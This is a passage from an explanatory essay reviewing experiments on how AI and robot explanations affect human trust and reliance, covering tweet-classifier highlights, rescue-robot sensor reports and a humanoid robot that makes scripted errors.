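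The software had three versions, which were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. Some people also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The faithful highlights marked words that had influenced the software's answer, and the others marked random words. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire, then how often people switched from a correct answer to the software's wrong one when they had the chance.

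| Software accuracy | Trust: faithful highlights | Trust: random highlights | Trust: none | Misled: faithful highlights | Misled: random highlights | Misled: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7% | 7% | 9% |

Accuracy affected stated trust more than explanations did. Every version of the software that was 97 per cent accurate scored higher than every version that was 76 per cent accurate, which in turn scored higher than every version of the least accurate software. Explanations never raised stated trust, and random highlights lowered it for the 76 per cent software.

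Among people using the most accurate software, those who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to be misled. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust, but the software misled them in 36 per cent of cases. If this result is right, even a faithful explanation can make people worse at catching errors, perhaps because highlighting sensible-looking words makes a wrong answer seem carefully reasoned.

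The 36 per cent figure is uncertain, though, because each group had only about 30 people, and each person had at most about one chance to be misled by software that is right 97 per cent of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and say the measure needs further validation.

The paper also concludes that an explanation can't trick people into trusting bad software, but the bad software it tested was wrong almost every time. People would notice that much sooner than they would notice a robot that is wrong one time in five. Random highlights also often look like nonsense, unlike a persuasive falsehood. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a robot gives a plausible but false reason.

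People can also trust a system too little because of how its explanations look. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested software that sorted images and explained its answers. People underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them, even though they could observe how well it performed. Similarly, if a robot's methods are sound but unfamiliar, its faithful answers might sound odd, and its owner might stop using it for tasks it does well.

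### What studies with robots have found

Many studies of robot explanations measure only what people say. In the 2020 experiment by Chen and colleagues, "trust" meant how much people believed the information in an explanation was correct. Participants looked at three planned routes, each with seven versions of the explanation. They gave higher ratings when the robot said it had moved east because this led to the shortest route than when it said only that it had moved east. Mentioning that a move kept more options open made little difference.

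People also trusted an explanation less when it covered only the most important moves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a full list of moves seemed better supported because it was longer, although it had no more support. Every route was the best available, so there were no bad plans to catch, and participants never had to decide whether to follow a plan. The study therefore measured trust in the explanation, not reliance on the robot.

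In the online part of *REX*, people trusted a robot more when it repaired its plan and explained the change, but the study measured trust only with a questionnaire. Participants read about a robot that neither repaired its plan nor explained itself, and about three versions that did both, with increasingly detailed explanations. To tell whether the repair or the explanation raised trust, the study would have needed one robot that repaired its plan without explaining the change and another that explained the problem without fixing it.

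The experiments that Gurney and colleagues reanalysed come closer to testing good reliance. In the first, apparently published in 2016, a robot went ahead into eight buildings on each of three missions and told its human partner whether protective gear was necessary. Putting on the gear took time, but a person who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation. One robot was always right, while the other was right 80 per cent of the time because its faulty camera couldn't detect armed people.

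Some versions of the robot gave no explanation. Others gave a confidence level, such as 78 per cent, or described what two or three of their sensors had detected. When the robot had the faulty camera, people who got better explanations made better decisions, probably because they could compare the sensor reports with what happened and learn when to be suspicious. If the robot reported that its camera had found nobody, they would then have a reason to put on the gear, even though the robot said the building was safe.

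In the second experiment, people worked with one of three robots through 45 buildings. One robot gave no explanation, another explained its decision, and the third also said what it had learned from its mistakes. People with the third robot followed its advice more often and made more correct decisions than the other groups. The extra compliance came mainly when the robot advised against wearing the gear, which was dangerous advice to follow if it was wrong. These results are among the more encouraging for explanations because the researchers measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. But participants quickly learned whether each recommendation had been right, which people using a robot at home often don't.

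### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 29 July 2026) reports the most recent large test of trust and behaviour together, which concerned a robot's manner. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded. For the others, it said the same things without moving.

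Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the tasks. In one, each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings and could change the order after hearing Pepper's criticism. The first two rounds went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its suggestions with illogical reasons.

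After the errors began, Pepper's influence on people's choices fell by more than half. People said they trusted the robot less whether or not it was expressive, but this drop in trust was clearly linked to their behavior only when the robot was expressive. With the expressive robot, higher levels of the hormone oxytocin were also associated with lower trust. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of wariness, although oxytocin is better known for its role in bonding.

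The study also suggests that an empty reason isn't enough to persuade people. Pepper still gave a reason for each suggestion in the third round, but people followed its suggestions less. We can't tell how much of this drop was due to the bad reasons, because Pepper was also interrupting people and making irrelevant remarks.

It also doesn't show that people relied on Pepper when they should. The five paintings had no right order, so nobody could count how often people rejected good advice along with bad. In the main procedure, the errors always came last, when people may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues report that additional analyses with a varied order gave a little support for the same pattern. The participants were all men, and the researchers used only one model of robot. According to DT Next's *New brain study*, the team plans to investigate whether a robot can rebuild trust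 by acknowledging an error or apologising.

### Whether explanations calibrate trust

The evidence supports three views of how explanations affect trust. Sanneman and Shah expect explanations to calibrate trust by telling people what a robot can and can't do, and the faulty-camera experiments suggest this can work. The diet app study suggests explanations may raise trust even when they contain very little information. The tweet experiment and the Pepper study suggest the system's performance matters more than how it explains or presents itself.

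The third view seems right about overall trust. People who watch a robot fail will probably trust it less, and they usually should. But they can't identify which recommendation is wrong from the robot's overall reliability alone. In the invented example, a person who knows only that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time can do no better than follow it every time and make 80 correct decisions. To do better, the person needs information about the individual case, from their own knowledge or from the robot's explanation.

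An explanation can provide that information only if it tends to differ between right and wrong recommendations in a way the listener can recognise. The sensor reports probably did this, because people could learn that one sensor was unreliable. An empty reason sounds the same either way, and a persuasive false one may hide the difference. This would explain why some explanations improve decisions and others only raise ratings. To confirm it, researchers would need to vary reliability and faithfulness separately in the same experiment.

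The man who didn't receive his tablets needs the same kind of answer as the sensor reports. "You've already taken them" gives him only the robot's conclusion. "Tonight's compartment was empty when I checked at six" also gives him the evidence, and he may remember emptying it himself that morning to clean it.
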